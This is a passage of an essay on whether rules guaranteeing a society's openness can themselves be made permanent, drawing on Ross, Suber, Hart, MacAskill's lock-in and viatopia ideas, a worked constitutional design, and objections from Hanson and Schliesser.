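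Lawyers know a version of this puzzle. The Danish jurist Alf Ross asked whether a constitution's amendment rule can be used to amend itself. The philosopher Peter Suber sets out the argument step by step. Suber, in *Self-Application*, supposes that the old rule makes an amendment valid only if three quarters of the states ratify it within seven years. The states follow this procedure and adopt a new rule, with a different and incompatible test. Ross treats the change as a piece of reasoning:

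- An amendment is valid if, and only if, it passes the old test.
- The new rule has passed the old test.
- Therefore the new rule is valid, and an amendment is valid if, and only if, it passes the new test.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, which gives the new rule all its authority. Ross argues that this is a problem even if the two rules are never in force at the same time, because the new rule still has to be derived from the old one, and nobody can validly derive a statement from its opposite.

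Ross thought that an unwritten, unchangeable rule must stand above every constitution. It tells people to obey the authority that the amendment rule sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on for ever. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, replies that a gap in the logic is no evidence that such a rule exists, and that if every law had to follow from an earlier one, the chain would go back without end and there could be no law. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, he argues that a rule is law because officials and citizens accept it as law. Similarly, two people who have signed a contract that forbids changes can still agree to change it, because their agreement gave the contract its force.

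In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) concludes that law can tolerate paradox but "cannot tolerate immutability", and the facts support him. He reports that 47 of the 50 American states have used their amendment rules to amend those same rules, and that no court has ever objected.

A legislator who wants to protect a rule for ever might write a clause that also protects itself. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Without the words "nor this sentence", people could use a *double amendment*, which repeals the protection first and then the rule it protected. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) examines whether double amendment works against the protected cores of modern constitutions. Portugal did something close to it in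 1989, when it removed collective ownership from its list of unamendable principles.

Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power clears up most of the puzzle about openness. A *self-embracing* power can do anything, including limit or abolish itself, while a *continuing* power can do anything except reduce its own future power. Some versions of Kant's ban imply a continuing power, and others imply a self-embracing one.

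| Rule | Is it consistent? | What could later people do? |
|---|---|---|
| "No rule is permanent", where this rule is itself permanent | No, it breaks itself | Nothing, since there can be no such rule |
| "No rule except this one is permanent" | Yes, though the exception looks odd | Change anything except their successors' power to change things |
| "No rule is permanent, including this one" | Yes | Change anything, and also end the power to change |

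Only the first version is contradictory. The second works in practice. On the traditional view, the British Parliament may pass any law except one that a later Parliament cannot repeal. John Stuart Mill made a similar exception for personal freedom, arguing that it does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. The exception is also justified, because a permanent creed takes away people's ability to correct it, and a permanent ban on such creeds only stops people from taking that ability away from others.

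The logical puzzle therefore has a solution, but the practical problem is harder than it was in 1990. Suber argues that law cannot be immutable because people can stop accepting it. Soldiers can refuse to enforce an old rule, judges can reinterpret it and crowds can ignore it. If AI systems like those *AGI and Lock-in* describes enforced a rule whether or not anyone still accepted it, the rule could be immutable. A badly written guarantee of openness could then trap a civilisation as firmly as a creed would.

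### Locking in a little to keep the rest open

MacAskill calls this problem the *lock-in paradox*. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he writes that society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He fears that if society did nothing, the cultures best at conquest or growth would decide the outcome. His examples of what to protect include free speech, cultural and political experiments, and perhaps international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

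These protections would allow what MacAskill and Toby Ord call the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for an intermediate stage from which a society is likely to reach a near-best future, although nobody in it has yet settled what that future would be. The long reflection is one possible version. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know which career to choose but knows that a good education will help. Utopians instead aim for a particular final society, but past utopias mostly look terrible to later readers. Others fix the most urgent problem and then the next, which MacAskill thinks gives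 too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

His provisional list begins with things that would help almost any society: wealth, scientific knowledge, trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that a society can better choose its direction if it keeps many futures possible, encourages people to reflect on their values, arranges debate so that better arguments win, and makes decisions in ways that help people get what they value. He also wants all this to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

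That final condition brings back the lock-in paradox, since somebody has to decide whether a reform improves the arrangements or overturns them. It is also hard to arrange for better arguments to win without someone to judge which are better. The 2026 list leaves out a society where many different moral views can flourish, which MacAskill had included in August 2025. Keeping many futures possible is not quite the same, because a population that agreed about everything could still have many options.

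Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a more exact proposal, which is to allow change only from endorsed sources such as voting or moral reflection. *AGI and Lock-in* describes people so unsure of their values that they want only to protect good conditions for later deliberation. Their arrangement would be stable against everything except the results of that deliberation. Anyone can count votes, but a government that controls the news can win a vote without persuading anybody fairly. Moral reflection is closer to what these people want to protect, but no one can count it, so some authority would have to certify that a change of mind was genuine.

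Another way to limit mistakes is to make commitments temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, for example twenty years, unless people reauthorise them. He thinks this makes most sense for questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as which rights to give AI systems or how to divide the resources of space. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because its first rules were temporary.

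The deadline could be a set amount of computation instead of a date. Digital minds that think a thousand times faster than people would experience Jefferson's nineteen years in a week. If a law came up for review after twenty calendar years, it would be twenty thousand years old to them.

### One design, worked through

Jefferson and Madison's dispute suggests that a society should choose between expiry and repeal separately for different kinds of law. Either rule favours people who can block legislation, because they can stop a law from being renewed or repealed. A society that wants to stay open can therefore let laws that restrict freedom expire, and keep laws that protect it in force until somebody repeals them.

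The following design for a large federation applies that idea. Voters can change most of it, and only the freedom to criticise and the guarantee of a next election are permanent.

| Part | What the constitution fixes | Who interprets it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Anyone may publicly question any rule, including this one, even in an emergency | The constitutional court | Speech stays legal, but nobody hears it |
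| Votes | Every adult has one vote, elections come every four years, and nobody may cancel the next one | The court, with an election board chosen by lot | The government redefines "adult" |
| Other rights | Parliament may suspend one for two years at a time, after which it returns unless Parliament votes again | The court | Parliament renews the suspension out of habit |
| Exit | Any adult may leave a community, with money for the journey and an education that makes leaving realistic | An inspector from outside the community | All communities become alike |
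| Review | Every twenty years, voters decide whether to call a convention that may rewrite everything except the permanent rules | The election board | Voters refuse without considering it |

Letting Parliament suspend a right temporarily, but not abolish it, follows Kant's exception for short, provisional arrangements and can help preserve the right. Suppose a proposal to abolish freedom of movement comes up once a decade, with a 5 per cent chance of passing each time. If abolition is permanent, the right has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If Parliament can only suspend it for two years, with an even chance of renewal each time, the average suspension lasts four years and people have the right about 98 per cent of the time.

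Britain did something similar during the Second World War. The Parliament elected in 1935 should have ended by 1940, but it passed a law in each of the next five years to extend its term by a year. The election came in July 1945, and Winston Churchill lost it. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, also had an expiry date, four years later. By then Hitler had banned every other party, and his parliament renewed the Act without difficulty. An expiry date helps only if people who oppose renewal can still speak and stand for election. For this reason the design never allows anyone to suspend criticism or elections. Britain's wartime extensions would have broken this rule, although they ended well. The rule provides certainty, but it has a real drawback, because a federation couldn't postpone an election even during an invasion.

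A permanent right to vote could still fail if the definition of who qualifies changed. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870. Yet in Louisiana, the number of black citizens registered to vote fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests. The federation could rule that nobody loses the vote unless most of those who would lose it agree. This rule would have protected Louisiana's voters, but it would cause trouble among digital minds. If a court ruled that every copy of a mind counts as an adult, a rich citizen could make enough copies to form a majority, and the copies would never agree to give up their votes.

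So a great deal depends on the judges. The court could have fifteen members who serve single terms of fifteen years. Parliament would choose five, the communities would choose five, and five would be drawn by lot from qualified lawyers. Every three years, one judge from each group would be replaced. A party that controlled both Parliament and the communities would gain two seats at a time, so it would need four rounds of appointments, spread over nine years, to get a majority of eight, and it would face at least two elections before then. This would slow capture but not prevent it, and it would not correct errors that all the judges share because they grew up in the same culture.

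New York already has a twenty-year review, in which voters decide whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. They have refused four times in a row, most recently in 2017. This could mean that they are content, that they fear what a convention might do, or that few of them gave the question much thought. Jefferson would say that they have at least had the chance. New York also avoids the gap in government that Madison warned about, because the existing constitution stays in force if voters refuse a convention.

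The federation must also decide whether AI systems should enforce the permanent rules. They could stop a determined government with a loyal army from cancelling an election, but they might also make a mistake in the definition of "adult" or "criticism" last for ever. A compromise would be to limit the AI systems to making sure that each review vote takes place, and to let voters decide in that vote whether to keep them. If voters dismissed them, elections would again depend on people's willingness to defend them, as they do now. This design cannot guarantee openness for a million years, but it can make a loss of openness hard to hide and usually short. The evidence that constitutions last longer when people can amend them gives some reason to accept this compromise.

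### A protector strong enough to be a danger

In his review of MacAskill's book, Robin Hanson argues that any central power able to secure a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could also freeze values, which is the outcome MacAskill fears. Hanson thinks values might eventually converge through competition, but might do so much faster if a central body regulated that competition. He doubts that deliberation by experts has changed values much in the past. He suspects many people favour regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair contest, though he accepts that MacAskill is less sure than most that he knows the best values.

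Interviewing MacAskill in 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin argues that if one group held a monopoly of power, an open and pluralistic process would last only as long as that group liked it. MacAskill agrees that there is a tension. He uses the word *lock-out* for locking in a deliberately open-ended process, and his model is the American Constitution. He also suggests a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Nobody yet knows how to govern or divide them, and a settler who leaves early may be impossible to overtake.

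This ban is a useful test of Hanson's objection because it requires so little. The authority would have to watch for launches, but not control what anybody believes. The fixed date also matters, because a ban that lasted until humanity was wise enough would need someone to judge when that was, and the judge could put it off for ever. Even so, enforcing the ban would require power over every country capable of a launch, and a body with that much power could decide in 2099 not to give it up.

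MacAskill's answer is to divide power (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). He thinks any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and is unlikely to improve them without equals who push back. If governments are going to develop superintelligent AI at all, he would prefer several democracies to do it together, because they are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five democracies had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about one in 3,000, but the chance that at least one would is 67 per cent. The agreement must therefore still work if a member becomes a dictatorship. The risks are also not independent, because the same technology could tempt all five governments at once.

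Hanson's objection succeeds against a single world authority with a broad duty to protect good deliberation. Such a duty would cover almost anything, and nobody else could correct the authority's mistakes. The objection is much weaker against several powers that jointly enforce a few narrow rules, each with an end date. But competition also carries a risk that Hanson's argument does not remove. If no one is strong enough to stop a conqueror, the first successful one decides which values last.

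### Who authorised the legislators?

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill and his movement make such plans as humanity's legislators, although nobody, living or future, has given them the authority. Most of MacAskill's examples of lasting values came from conquest, so Schliesser writes that, on the historical record, value lock-in is the project of "team evil". He would rather study which institutions prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. MacAskill praises China's Hundred Schools of Thought as a time when ideas were still fluid, and Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. Many rival states left room for many philosophies, although he thinks a society can have that variety without constant war.

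Nobody needs authority to propose a constitution in a book. Jefferson had none when he proposed that laws expire after nineteen years, nor did the women at Seneca Falls when they rewrote the Declaration, and a society that required permission for such proposals would be closed. Authority becomes a problem when somebody puts a proposal into effect. The delegates in Philadelphia exceeded their instructions, but they then had to persuade elected state conventions to ratify the Constitution. A company or government that trained AI systems to enforce its own idea of openness could impose that idea without ratification.

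Future people cannot agree in advance to commitments made today, however carefully the living consult each other. Leaving every commitment open to change does not solve this, because whoever seizes power later will not ask them either. Review dates partly solve the problem by giving a later say to people who had none at the beginning. Future people's inability to consent is another reason to make as little as possible permanent.

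MacAskill wants the future to have open-minded and morally exploratory values. Schliesser (2023) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating people who hold closed-minded views and want no moral exploration. He borrows Kukathas's idea that being forced to take part in what one finds repugnant is among the worst things that can happen to a person, and he predicts that a movement that ignores this will meet with anger and resistance.

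### Procedures that are not neutral

Schliesser's point leads to the charge that open procedures look neutral but favour liberal outcomes. The federation described above gives every child an education that makes leaving realistic, so some strict communities will lose members. The federation also lets anyone criticise a sacred law. Even a twenty-year review means that, for public purposes, what believers regard as God's command is a decision that voters may reconsider.

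Openness to change favours some ways of life over others, and its defenders do better to admit this. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls accepted that any just constitution would influence which ways of life last and gain followers. He claimed only that a state should not set out to favour one of them. Nozick's framework of voluntary communities also favours ways of life that can keep their members without force.

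Despite this bias, the federation's rules allow a strict community to keep its customs for a million years, provided that each generation accepts them. The Amish already live roughly this way. Young people choose as adults whether to be baptised and join the church for life, and most do. Their choice would be freer with more schooling, but some parents would object to that more than to any vote or review.

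Losing under an open procedure also differs from losing under a closed one. In the federation, people who think free criticism is a sin may say so, publish their reasons and try to persuade everyone else to keep silent voluntarily. If they ran a closed society, its critics would not have the same chance. This difference will not comfort parents whose children leave, or give them a reason to agree that the rules are fair by their own standards. The federation would still require them to live under a commitment they reject.
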